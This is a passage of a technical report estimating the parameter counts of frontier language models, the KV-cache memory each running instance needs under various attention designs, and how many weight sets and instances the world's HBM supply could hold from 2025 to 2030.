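Most large services also run a small draft model, which guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them all in one pass. One made for Kimi K2.5, z-lab's *Kimi K2.5 DFlash*, has 3 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 6 GB, about 1% of the main model's size. Undoing wrong guesses can take more memory. Most of K3's attention layers keep a running summary of the text that changes with every token, and a simple server saves a copy after each guess. Based on the sizes LMSYS gives, these copies take about 3.5 GB for every running session. LMSYS now stores only the inputs needed to recompute the summary, which cuts this to about 0.1 GB.

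Adding a fifth to the formula's result covers the higher-precision parts, a draft model and a few spare experts. At 4 bits, the total is 0.6 bytes per parameter, or about 1.7 terabytes (TB) for K3.1 Pro.

### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many parameters their leading models have. Outsiders infer the counts from the models' price, speed, knowledge and the hardware they run on, and their estimates often differ severalfold.

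A model's price is evidence of its size because a model with more active parameters costs more to run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for K2.6. It guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells at about cost, and concludes that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6. Moonshot's own prices roughly follow size. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as K2.6 and costs 3.75 times as much per output token.

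Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists both models at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 3.3 times the price of K3. The same reasoning suggests about 350 billion active parameters if Anthropic's profit margin is the same as Moonshot's. The total also depends on the model's sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters. It would be 9 trillion at K3's ratio of 27, but 2.8 trillion at a ratio of 8. Companies also change prices for reasons unrelated to size. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Google had scheduled the price of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, 2026.

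Output speed is an even weaker guide to how much memory a model's weights need, because the same weights can run at very different speeds. For K3, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists 32.9 tokens per second, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives 62. vLLM reached 118 on 16 chips, and 370 after adding a draft model.

A newer method estimates a model's size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. Such facts, like the year a minor university opened, can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model has to store them in its weights. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models up to 1,400 of these questions. Among 93 open models of known size, the score rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score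 better than active ones did. Applying the same relationship to closed models gives estimates of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90% range 1.5 to 15 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11 trillion).

These estimates depend heavily on the scoring. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code for *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that it raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models, and that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems gave 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, but they took the change as a sign that the method was fragile and did not endorse the new numbers. Li has since removed many faulty questions and dropped the penalty for wrong answers. The revised method still puts Claude Opus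 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and Opus 4.5 at 892 billion, apparently because the newer model declines to answer more often. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest models are partly extrapolated.

Different methods can also give very different sizes for the same model. Alan Thompson, who keeps a table of model sizes, quotes an Epoch AI estimate of about 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's o1, possibly off by a factor of two. Li's first version gave 3.5 trillion for o1. For the leading models of 2026, 1 to 10 trillion parameters fits the evidence, and 3 to 5 trillion seems most likely, since K3.1 Pro comes close to those models with 2.8 trillion. Simon Willison thinks Fable 5 may be the largest model yet from any company, judging by its speed, price and knowledge.

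### Nesov's projection to 2030

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, published a hardware-based projection of model size in 2026. He estimated the largest model developers could serve at a reasonable speed and the largest they would have the resources to train, then took the smaller of the two.

The serving limit assumes that half of each scale-up system's HBM holds weights and the other half holds KV caches. A model too large for one system can be spread over several in a row, with each token passing through all of them in turn. A token then has to wait while every system reads its weights. Nesov sets a ceiling of 80 tokens per second for each user and assumes that a draft model triples the speed, so one pass through the whole chain may take at most 37.5 milliseconds. If reading a system's entire memory takes *T* milliseconds, a chain of *N* systems needs

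*T × (N + 1) / 2 ≤ 37.5*

The *N* halves are the weights in each system. The extra half is the token's share of the caches, because each system reads only the caches of the sessions passing through it at that moment. *T* is 24 for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which allows two racks, and about 13 for a rack of the newer Rubin chips, which allows four. At 4 bits per parameter, half of a system's memory holds as many parameters as the whole memory has bytes, so two 14 TB racks can serve a model with about 27 trillion parameters.

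The training limit starts from electricity. Nesov guesses that a leading company will use 0.3 gigawatts to train its largest model of 2026, 1 gigawatt for 2027 and 3 gigawatts for 2028. He assumes three months of training with the chips at 40% of their rated speed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text, and he takes 120 tokens per active parameter as the best ratio for a model with a sparsity of 8. For 2026, this gives

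*1.3 × 10²⁷ operations = 6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters)*

so the model has 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total.

From 2027 on, developers run short of text. Nesov assumes that 200 trillion different tokens exist to train on. The 2028 model, with a sparsity of 30 and a best ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter, would ideally have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times what is available. He splits this factor equally between model size and repetition, so the model has 2.1 times as many active parameters and trains on all the text 2.1 times. It then has 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total.

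| Year | Largest model the hardware could serve | Training operations | Tokens wanted | Active parameters | Sparsity | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 8 | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 83 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 8 | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 442 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 30 | 240 trillion |
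| 2029 | 1,700 trillion | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 trillion | 22 trillion | 30 | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 2,900 trillion | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 trillion | 26 trillion | 30 | 790 trillion |

The hardware could serve a larger model than the projected one in every year shown. In 2024, by contrast, training budgets would have supported a model with 4.2 trillion parameters, but the servers of the time could handle only about 1.3 trillion. For 2023 the method gives about 1.4 trillion, not far from the 1.8 trillion that rumors attributed to GPT-4.

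### How well the assumptions hold up

The eightfold jump from 2027 to 2028 comes mostly from sparsity. Active parameters only double, while the ratio of total to active parameters rises from 8 to 30. If the ratio stayed at 8, the same method would give about 75 trillion parameters in 2028, 210 trillion in 2029 and 250 trillion in 2030.

High sparsity is feasible, since the ratio of total to active parameters is 31 in K2.6 and 27 in K3. Nesov thinks Chinese developers choose high ratios because they lack the computing power to train and run more active parameters, and that a model of the same total size would be better with more of them active. A company with plenty of memory would still want inactive parameters, because they add little to the arithmetic for each token. Nesov estimates that raising the ratio from 8 to 30 improves a model as much as doubling the training compute.

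Repeated text may reduce the benefit of sparsity. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same amount of text while varying how much of it was repeated. Performance began to fall when ordinary models were trained on all their text about 8 times, and sparse (mixture-of-experts) models about 4 times. The models Nesov projects for 2028 to 2030 would be trained on their text two to three times, which is below both thresholds, and the sparse models in the experiments still beat ordinary ones at up to 16 repetitions. However, the damage grew with total parameters and began at fewer repetitions in larger and sparser models. The largest model in the study had 8.5 billion parameters, about a 28,000th of the 2028 projection. Nesov says it is unclear how much of the gain from sparsity would remain when text is scarce.

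Other commenters questioned the amount of text and the best ratio of text to parameters. One pointed out that companies may have far more than 200 trillion tokens, counting video, images and code from their users. In Nesov's method more text means a smaller model, so doubling the supply would cut the 2028 model to 170 trillion parameters. Another cited research suggesting that the best ratio rises as training runs grow. Nesov replied that he takes the ratio from experiments and expects it to stay fairly stable. Doubling the ratio would make the 2028 model only 16% smaller, because the shortage of text favors a larger model.

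The assumption of 4-bit weights fits the best open models, though closed developers don't say what they use. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is labeled "8-bit precision", which may refer only to the 8-bit numbers that K3 computes between layers. Serving at 8 bits would double the memory needed for each set of weights, but Nesov's models could still be served, because most of them leave memory to spare.

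Hardware delays are a greater risk to the 2028 limit. It depends on Nvidia's Kyber racks, which hold 110 TB of HBM each and which Nesov expects to be widely installed that year. A commenter mentioned reports that Kyber will be delayed and will no longer arrive with the Rubin Ultra chip. Without Kyber, developers might have to use the kind of rack that sets the 2027 limit of 83 trillion. Nvidia's plans to put less memory on each chip could also lower the 2028 limit.

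One objection to this ceiling is that developers could spread a model's experts over many racks. Nesov accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would be fast and cheap enough for models too big for a short chain of racks. vLLM's experience with K3 gives his doubt some support, since spreading experts widely can slow each user's output when the network can't keep up. He thinks developers will probably reach at least the projected sizes, because active parameters and KV caches account for most of the cost of running a model.

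The cost of running larger models could still limit their size. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model would cost 3.3 times as much per token to run as the 2026 one, even on better chips, which suggests prices of $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. Customers might pay that for the hardest work, but a developer would have good reason to offer a smaller model for everything else.

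### The same ability in a smaller model

Models of a given ability keep getting cheaper to run. K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks as GPT-5 had nine months earlier. Epoch AI expects small models to keep catching up quickly with today's frontier. In late 2026 the small models Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a hundredth of Fable 5's prices.

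A model's ability can also improve without a change in size. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, but it scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, compared with 56% for K3. In Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with agents, K3 beat the average model by 0.9 percentage points and K3.1 Pro beat it by 5.1, as 问舟 reports.

The number of parameters needed to store knowledge hasn't fallen in this way. Li cites a research claim that ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, but found no such trend for obscure facts. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones stored no measurably more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence criticized much else in the study but confirmed this result. A small model running as an agent with a search tool can look facts up, so it may not need to store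 them. A larger model probably keeps an advantage in work that depends on recognizing what is relevant across a whole field.

Developers have so far used much of the efficiency gain to build better models instead of smaller ones. The parameter counts of leading open models grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, from 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 2.8 trillion for K3 in July 2026.

### Sizes for each year

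The table gives three possible sizes for the leading models that companies run at large scale. In the small case, developers use all efficiency gains to save memory, and the models that handle most of the workload stay at 1 trillion parameters, the size of K2.6. The middle case starts at 4 trillion in 2026, between Li's estimates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and grows by a factor of 2.6 each year. The large case is Nesov's projection. The memory figures use 0.6 bytes per parameter and exclude KV caches.

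| Year | Total parameters, in trillions (small / middle / large) | Memory for one weight set, in TB (small / middle / large) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 / 4 / 10 | 0.6 / 2.4 / 6 |
| 2027 | 1 / 10 / 30 | 0.6 / 6 / 18 |
| 2028 | 1 / 27 / 240 | 0.6 / 16 / 140 |
| 2029 | 1 / 70 / 650 | 0.6 / 42 / 390 |
| 2030 | 1 / 180 / 790 | 0.6 / 110 / 470 |

The middle case is the most likely of the three through 2027. Its later figures extrapolate a growth rate measured over only 18 months and could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The large case requires high sparsity, rapid growth in training budgets and new racks, all by 2028, when a single set of weights would fill more than ten of today's 72-chip GB200 racks. Companies will run models of several sizes at once, so even if the largest model reaches hundreds of trillions of parameters, most instances may be of much smaller models.

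## How much memory each running instance adds

Each instance needs memory for its own KV cache, on top of the memory that the weights take up. How fast the cache grows depends on attention, the part of each layer that lets a token use information from earlier tokens.

Attention works through parallel units called heads. For each new token, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens, and mixes those tokens' values, with the most weight on the closest matches. The model can discard old queries, but it needs every old key and value. In a standard design, the cache for one instance therefore takes up

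*2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number*

The 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. *Layers* is the number of attention layers, each of which has its own keys and values. *KV heads* is how many separate keys a layer stores for each token, and *head dimension* is how many numbers each key contains. *Tokens* is the length of the context so far. *Bytes per number* depends on the precision, as it does for weights.

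Li and colleagues apply the formula to a model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. An 8,000-token context therefore takes 2.6 GB, and a 128,000-token context takes 42 GB. The model's weights take 140 GB at the same precision, so the KV caches of four instances with 128,000-token contexts take more memory than the weights.

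### Attention designs that shrink the cache

Llama's cache would be larger still without grouped-query attention, which makes several heads share one set of keys and values. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own set. Models of Llama's size often keep only 8 sets per layer. Kimi K3 has 96 heads with a dimension of 128. If each head had a separate key and value, K3 would need about 49 KB per token in every layer at 16 bits, according to *Kimi K3: Architecture and SGLang Day-0 Support*, a blog post from the model-serving program SGLang. At that rate, 8,000 tokens would take 37 GB over 93 layers.

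Kimi K2.6 and several other large models use multi-head latent attention instead. A layer stores one compressed list of numbers per token, called a latent, from which the model can work out the keys and values for all its heads. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), layers of this kind in two smaller Kimi models store 576 numbers per token. Of these, 512 are the latent and 64 form a key that carries the token's position. The formula becomes

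*layers × 576 × tokens × bytes per number*

With latent attention, the cache size no longer depends on the number of heads, and there is no factor of 2 for storing keys and values separately. However, Epoch AI estimates that latent attention roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic for each token, compared with multi-head attention of the same shape. This is often a good trade, because during decode the chip usually has spare arithmetic capacity while it waits for data from memory.

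The model card for *Kimi K2.6* lists 61 layers. At the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI assumes for the cache, each token takes 61 × 576 × 1 = 35,136 bytes, or about 35 KB. An instance needs 0.28 GB at 8,000 tokens, 4.5 GB at 128,000 and 35 GB at a million. The last figure is hypothetical, because K2.6 accepts at most about 256,000 tokens, which take 9 GB. K2.6 has 14 times as many parameters as the Llama model but stores about a ninth as much per token, partly because of the 8-bit storage. At equal precision it stores about a fifth as much.

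GLM-5.2, another large Chinese model, also stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers. In 21 layers it adds a 128-number key for an indexer, which picks the earlier tokens to read. *FlashOffloading* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the total as (78 × 576 + 21 × 128) × 2 = 95,232 bytes per token at 16 bits. At 8 bits it would be 48 KB, about a third more than K2.6, mostly because GLM-5.2 has more layers.

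### Limits on actual chips

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much cache fits on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory when running Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The serving program could use 85% of the memory and, after loading the weights, reported room for 245,088 tokens. Dividing that total by each instance's context length gives the number of instances that fit.

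| Tokens per instance | Instances that fit |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 119 |
| 8,192 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 14 |
| 32,768 | 7 |

Verma did not run the 120th short instance or the eighth long one. In practice the limit is lower, because a server can't fill its memory completely.

The result fits the general formula. If the weights take 28 GB at 16 bits, about 40 GB of the permitted 68 GB is left for the cache, or roughly 160 KB per token. That is more than four times what K2.6 uses, although K2.6 has about 70 times as many parameters, so a model's size is a poor guide to the size of its cache.

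Large models with latent attention run into the same limit at longer contexts. Wang and colleagues, mostly at Huawei, ran GLM-5.2 on two servers with 32 Huawei processors, divided into 16 groups that each handled their own sessions. They measured 29 GB left for caches in each group after the weights and temporary data, which is enough for nine instances at 32,000 tokens. A single instance at 512,000 tokens needs 49 GB, so it doesn't fit.

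### How long agents' contexts are

Epoch AI uses 8,000 input tokens to represent general use, and 25,000 or 128,000 for agents. Records of coding agents support the 128,000 figure. In the sessions *TraceLab* (2026) covers, the median call to the model had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, 875 new tokens of input and 214 tokens of output. An instance of K2.6 with that much context would need 4.2 GB for its cache.

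Long sessions make more calls, so a median over calls gives them more weight, and the typical session may be shorter than the median suggests. Agent software also limits growth by condensing the context when it nears the model's maximum. The pattern of long histories and short outputs appears elsewhere too. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that coding agents take orders of magnitude more turns than other uses of language models. If they didn't reuse caches between turns, they would process about 21 times as many input tokens per output token as chatbots do.

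The largest agent tasks need far more memory. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) examines several agent workloads, including two commercial coding agents that together had over 27,000 active sessions at their peak. Keeping the reusable context would take between 3 and 134 GB with the model GLM-4.7. Some of these agents start sub-agents with their own contexts. A sub-agent may need its cache again or finish after a single call, and the server can't determine which from the text alone.

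Agents also wait for tools for unpredictable lengths of time, and an agent's cache takes up HBM during the wait unless the server evicts it. If the server does evict it, it may have to recompute a hundred thousand tokens a moment later. In the TraceLab data, most evicted caches were found missing after a pause for the user to read and reply, so an agent whose user has gone quiet often no longer has its cache in HBM.

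### Contexts that instances share

Many agents start from the same instructions, tool descriptions or code. If two contexts begin with the same tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are also the same, so one copy can serve both. Servers do this by dividing the cache into small blocks and keeping a table for each session that lists its blocks in order. Several tables can point to the same block. Once the contexts diverge, each session gets its own new blocks.

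Sharing context between sessions can save a lot of memory. *Bridging LLM Serving and CXL-SSDs with Chunk-Aware KV Cache Management* (2026) tests a synthetic coding workload with 48 sessions in five groups, each working on its own code repository. Sessions start with 128,000 tokens and grow to as many as 160,000. If every session reached full length, K2.6 would need 270 GB for them without sharing, an average of 5.6 GB per instance. If all the sessions in each group shared their whole starting context, the total would fall to 76 GB, or 1.6 GB per instance.

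That example has an unusually large shared start, and there is little public data on how much real sessions have in common. In the TraceLab data, servers found 95.7% of the tokens they looked for already in a cache, but most of those tokens came from the same session's own history rather than from other sessions. Reusing them saves prefill work but doesn't reduce the memory the session needs. Sharing normally requires sessions to run on the same weight set, because each copy of a model keeps its own pool of caches. To benefit, an operator has to send similar sessions to the same copy.

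### Smaller caches for the same context

The simplest way to shrink a cache is to store each number with fewer bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek that stores position data at 16 bits and the rest of the cache at 8, which nearly halves the cache. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, stores most of the cache at about 4 bits, but keeps the keys and values of the most recent tokens at 8 because the model was more sensitive to rounding there. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports only a marginal loss of performance after training the model with the rounding in place.

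DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines this with three other savings that multiply together:

- each entry is a compressed latent that all the heads share;
- the model can merge several neighbouring tokens into one entry;
- many layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer instead of storing their own.

Altogether the cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. A context of 128,000 tokens needs 0.11 GB, and a million tokens need 0.9 GB. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens in full, which adds a small fixed amount.

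DeepSeek's own tests suggest that such a small cache makes the model only modestly worse at using its context. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and matches closed frontier models on several agent benchmarks, though it trails the largest models on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. That gap may come more from its size than from its cache. Compression also works in a bigger model. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs a tenth of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 2% of what a common form of grouped-query attention would need.

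Kimi K3 uses a form of linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers replace the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size matrix that each new token updates. According to the SGLang post, these matrices take up about 54 MB per instance on each of eight chips, or 0.43 GB in total, whatever the length of the context. Only the other 24 layers, which use latent attention, add to the cache as the context grows. At 16 bits per value, they add 24 × 576 × 2 bytes, or about 28 KB, per token.

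At a million tokens, K3 needs about 28 GB, compared with more than 100 GB if all 93 layers used latent attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives a much larger saving, a factor of about 107, but its baseline is a model with no compression, so most of that factor comes from latent attention. Below about 5,500 tokens, the fixed matrices take up more memory than latent attention would in the same layers.

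A fixed-size matrix can store only a limited amount of information. In an example from the SGLang post, a man lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. Simple linear attention adds the second fact on top of the first, so the model may retrieve a blend of the two cities. K3 uses a rule that overwrites outdated entries and lets old ones fade, but unrelated facts can still interfere with each other in a long context. K3's other 24 layers keep a full record of the text.

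The matrices are also harder to share between instances because each new token overwrites them, whereas an ordinary cache block never changes once the server has filled it. When several instances start from the same text, the server keeps a read-only copy of the matrices from the end of that text and gives each instance its own copy to modify. Each instance therefore still needs its own 0.43 GB.

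This table compares the designs at the precisions given above.

| Model | Cache per token | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B type, 16-bit | 328 KB | 2.6 GB | 42 GB | 328 GB |
| GLM-5.2, 16-bit | 95 KB | 0.8 GB | 12 GB | 95 GB |
| Kimi K2.6, 8-bit | 35 KB | 0.3 GB | 4.5 GB | 35 GB |
| Kimi K3, 16-bit | 28 KB, plus 0.43 GB per instance | 0.7 GB | 4.0 GB | 28 GB |
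| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mostly 4-bit | 0.9 KB | 0.01 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.9 GB |

These figures assume that the operator stores each cache only once. Latent attention makes that harder, because every head needs the whole latent. If the operator splits K3's heads across eight chips, each chip needs the full 28 KB per token, so the group holds eight copies. The operator can avoid this by keeping each session on one chip, but then every chip needs all of the attention weights.

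### Reading less without storing less

Some designs that developers advertise as efficient for long contexts don't shrink the cache. GLM-5.2 uses sparse attention, in which an indexer scores each earlier token for relevance and the model reads the full cache entries of only the top 2,048. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the model reads less than 2% of the full entries at each step. It still has to keep the rest because it may select different ones for the next token. The indexer's own keys make the cache about 6% larger.

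Kimi K3.1 Pro made the same change. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it replaces K3's 24 latent-attention layers with sparse ones that each read up to 2,048 positions, while all earlier tokens stay available. Its cache is therefore probably no smaller than K3's. If each of the 24 layers stores an index key as large as GLM-5.2's, at the same precision, the part of the cache that grows with context would be 22% larger than K3's.

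Sparse attention saves bandwidth and arithmetic, so a server can produce tokens faster, but it doesn't increase the number of instances that fit in HBM. It does make moving most of a cache to ordinary memory more practical, since each step uses so little of it. Grouped-query attention, latent attention, lower precision, merged tokens, shared layers and fixed-size states all reduce how much the server has to store, and usually how much it has to read.

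### Why caches grow more slowly than models

Nesov argues that the cache per token will grow much more slowly than the model. The 240-trillion-parameter model he projects for 2028 is 24 times as large as his 2026 model. The number of active parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of the layer's width, because its weights form matrices that are wide in both directions. The keys and values are lists of numbers, so they grow in proportion to the width. The cache per token should then grow with the square root of the active parameters. Active parameters rise about sixfold between the two models, from 1.3 to 7.9 trillion, so the cache per token should be about 2.5 times as large. Adding more experts increases total parameters without adding to the cache.

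The argument is weaker if developers make models deeper, because each extra layer normally adds its own cache. If depth and width grew at the same rate, a sixfold increase in active parameters would enlarge the cache by a factor of about 3.3, still far below 24.

Actual models have had smaller caches than the square-root rule predicts. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as K2.6, but at equal precision its cache grows less than half as much per token as K2.6's. With latent attention, a wider model doesn't need a larger cache if its developer keeps the latent at 512 numbers.

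Longer contexts could use up these savings. Nesov expects developers to raise the maximum context length as the cost of each token's cache falls relative to other costs. An instance needs as much memory as before if its cache per token halves but its context doubles in length.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The following estimates are for an agent at work.

| Case | Memory per instance | Basis |
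|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 GB | 128,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache |
| Middle | 5 GB | 128,000 tokens with a cache like that of Kimi K2.6 or K3, plus some room to grow |
| High | 40 GB | A million tokens with a cache like K2.6's, or 128,000 with ordinary grouped-query attention |

The middle case combines the context length seen in coding agents with the designs of two recent large open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how their models store context, so the figure for their agents could easily be several times higher or lower. None of the cases accounts for instances sharing stored context, which could bring the middle figure below 2 GB for a group of agents working on the same code. A short chat needs much less than 5 GB, and with K2.6 it falls between the low and middle cases.

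The estimates stay the same for every year through 2030 because there is no good basis for projecting a trend. Larger models and longer contexts increase the memory each instance adds, while better compression reduces it. DeepSeek has published its compression method, so other developers could move towards the low case within a model generation or two if HBM remains scarce.

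## How many models and instances the world's memory could hold

To find how many instances a machine can hold, subtract the weights from its memory and divide the rest by the cache each instance needs. A system with memory capacity *C*, one weight set of size *W* and a cache of *K* per instance holds

*(C − W) / K*

instances, and multiplying by the number of systems gives a total. If a system holds several weight sets, their combined size replaces *W*, so every extra copy of the model leaves room for fewer instances.

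Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025. Both kinds have 72 GPUs, but a GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of HBM and a GB300 rack has 20.7 TB. If every rack holds one 500 GB copy of Kimi K2.6, and every instance has a context of 128,000 tokens, which takes 4.5 GB, then a GB200 rack can hold (13,400 − 500) / 4.5, or about 2,900 instances, and a GB300 rack can hold about 4,500. All the racks together could hold about 170 million instances.

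| Tokens per instance | Cache per instance | Instances per GB200 rack | Instances per GB300 rack | All 48,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 46,000 | 72,000 | 2.8 billion |
| 128,000 | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | 4,500 | 170 million |
| 256,000 | 9 GB | 1,400 | 2,200 | 86 million |
| 1 million | 35 GB | 370 | 580 | 22 million |

K2.6 itself can't accept a million tokens, but other models can.

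The weights barely affect these totals. The 48,000 copies of K2.6 take up 3% of the racks' memory. Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large as K2.6, but its cache is slightly smaller, at 4.0 GB for 128,000 tokens, so the same racks could hold about 180 million instances of it.

The layout of the cache matters more. Splitting the attention heads across eight chips, which stores every cache eight times, would cut the number of instances from 170 million to about 21 million. Servers also need some free memory. If they leave 15% unused, as in Verma's test on a single H100, the racks hold about 145 million instances instead of 170 million.

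The formula sets no minimum speed for each instance. Epoch AI estimates that these racks could produce about 500 million output tokens per second for requests with 128,000 input tokens, or about three per second for each of the 170 million instances. That estimate assumes the racks process the whole input from scratch for every request, which agents with a saved cache mostly avoid.

### One stock of memory, many possible counts

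The forecast of 6.9 EB of HBM output for 2028 shows how much the answer depends on what is counted. Dividing that one year's output by different sizes gives:

| If all the memory held | Number |
|---|---|
| Weight sets of 0.5 TB, the size of K2.6 | 14 million |
| Weight sets of 5 TB, or 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 1.4 million |
| Weight sets of 120 TB, or 240 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 57,500 |
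| Caches of 4.5 GB | 1.5 billion |

The largest number is about 27,000 times the smallest. None of the four describes a working system, because weights without caches sit idle and caches without weights can't produce anything. A real system has to divide its memory between the two, and the batch size sets the division. If each weight set serves *B* instances, it needs *W + B × K* of memory in total, so

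*weight sets = C / (W + B × K)*

and the number of instances is *B* times that.

If 6.9 EB of memory is available, each set of weights takes 5 TB, and each instance's cache takes 4.5 GB, then a batch size of 100 allows 1.3 million weight sets and 127 million instances. At a batch size of 1,111, the caches take up as much memory as the weights, and the memory can hold 690,000 weight sets and 770 million instances. At 10,000, the number of weight sets falls to 138,000 and the number of instances rises to 1.4 billion.

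The even split is a useful reference point because no other split can more than double either count. Giving caches all the memory instead of half would only double the number of instances. Small batches can make the number of instances much lower, though, as the batch size of 100 shows.

### Estimates for 2025 to 2030

The next table uses the central estimate of memory available for inference and splits it equally between weights and caches, as Nesov does. The number of weight sets is calculated from the three model sizes projected for each year, and the number of instances from the three cache sizes. The model size projections start in 2026, so the 2025 counts use assumed sizes of 4, 1.5 and 1 trillion parameters. The largest is roughly what 2024 training budgets would have supported, and the middle one is the 2026 middle case divided by one year's growth.

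| Year | Memory for inference, EB (low / central / high) | Weight sets (large / middle / small model) | Instances (40 / 5 / 0.1 GB of cache each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.9 / 1.6 / 2.5 | 330,000 / 890,000 / 1.3 million | 20 million / 160 million / 8 billion |
| 2026 | 1.8 / 3.2 / 5.1 | 270,000 / 670,000 / 2.7 million | 40 million / 320 million / 16 billion |
| 2027 | 3.2 / 5.8 / 9.1 | 160,000 / 480,000 / 4.8 million | 73 million / 580 million / 29 billion |
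| 2028 | 4.9 / 9.1 / 14.8 | 33,000 / 280,000 / 7.6 million | 110 million / 910 million / 46 billion |
| 2029 | 6.5 / 12.7 / 21.9 | 16,000 / 150,000 / 11 million | 160 million / 1.3 billion / 64 billion |
| 2030 | 8.0 / 16.8 / 31.4 | 18,000 / 76,000 / 14 million | 210 million / 1.7 billion / 84 billion |

All figures are for the end of the year. The low supply case cuts both counts roughly in half, and the high case multiplies them by 1.6 to 1.9. For 2030, the number of instances ranges from 100 million, with low supply and 40 GB caches, to 157 billion, with high supply and 0.1 GB caches. Each extreme requires supply and cache size to both lower the count or both raise it. The figures for 2029 and 2030 rest on assumed growth in memory output.

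The middle figure for 2025, 160 million, is close to the 170 million for Nvidia's racks partly by coincidence. The table assumes twice as much memory as the rack calculation but allots only half of it to caches, while the rack calculation allots nearly all of its memory to them.

A count of chips is a rough check on the 2025 row. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table implies about 2.6 EB of working memory at that date, for training and inference combined. The GB200 and GB300 racks contain 3.4 million of the chips and 0.8 EB of the memory, so the other 16.6 million chips would need to average about 110 GB each. That is between the memory of an H100 and that of an H200, so the average is plausible, though perhaps a little high.

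Memory is unlikely to limit how many *different* frontier models exist. Even the lowest count in the table is 16,000 weight sets, and only a handful of companies can afford to train models of that size, so nearly all the weight sets would be copies of a few models.

### Fewer weight sets, more instances

In the middle case, the number of weight sets falls from 890,000 in 2025 to 76,000 in 2030, while the number of instances rises tenfold. The average weight set serves 180 instances in 2025 and 22,000 in 2030. Whether the AI population appears to grow or shrink therefore depends on whether one counts sessions or copies of the weights.

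This happens whenever the memory supply grows more slowly than models but faster than caches. In the central estimate, memory for inference grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, while the largest open models have recently grown by a factor of 2.6 a year. If developers instead used efficiency gains to keep models at 1 trillion parameters, the number of weight sets would rise along with the number of instances.

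Operators can also fit more instances by keeping fewer copies of a model's weights, and the gain is greater for large models. The middle model for 2028, for example, has weights that need 16 TB. If two GB300 racks each hold their own copy, each rack has 4.7 TB left for caches, enough for 940 instances at 5 GB each, or 1,880 across both racks. If the racks share one copy, they have 25.4 TB left between them, enough for 5,080 instances, or 2.7 times as many. For K2.6, the same change would add only about 1%, because its weights take up so little of a rack.

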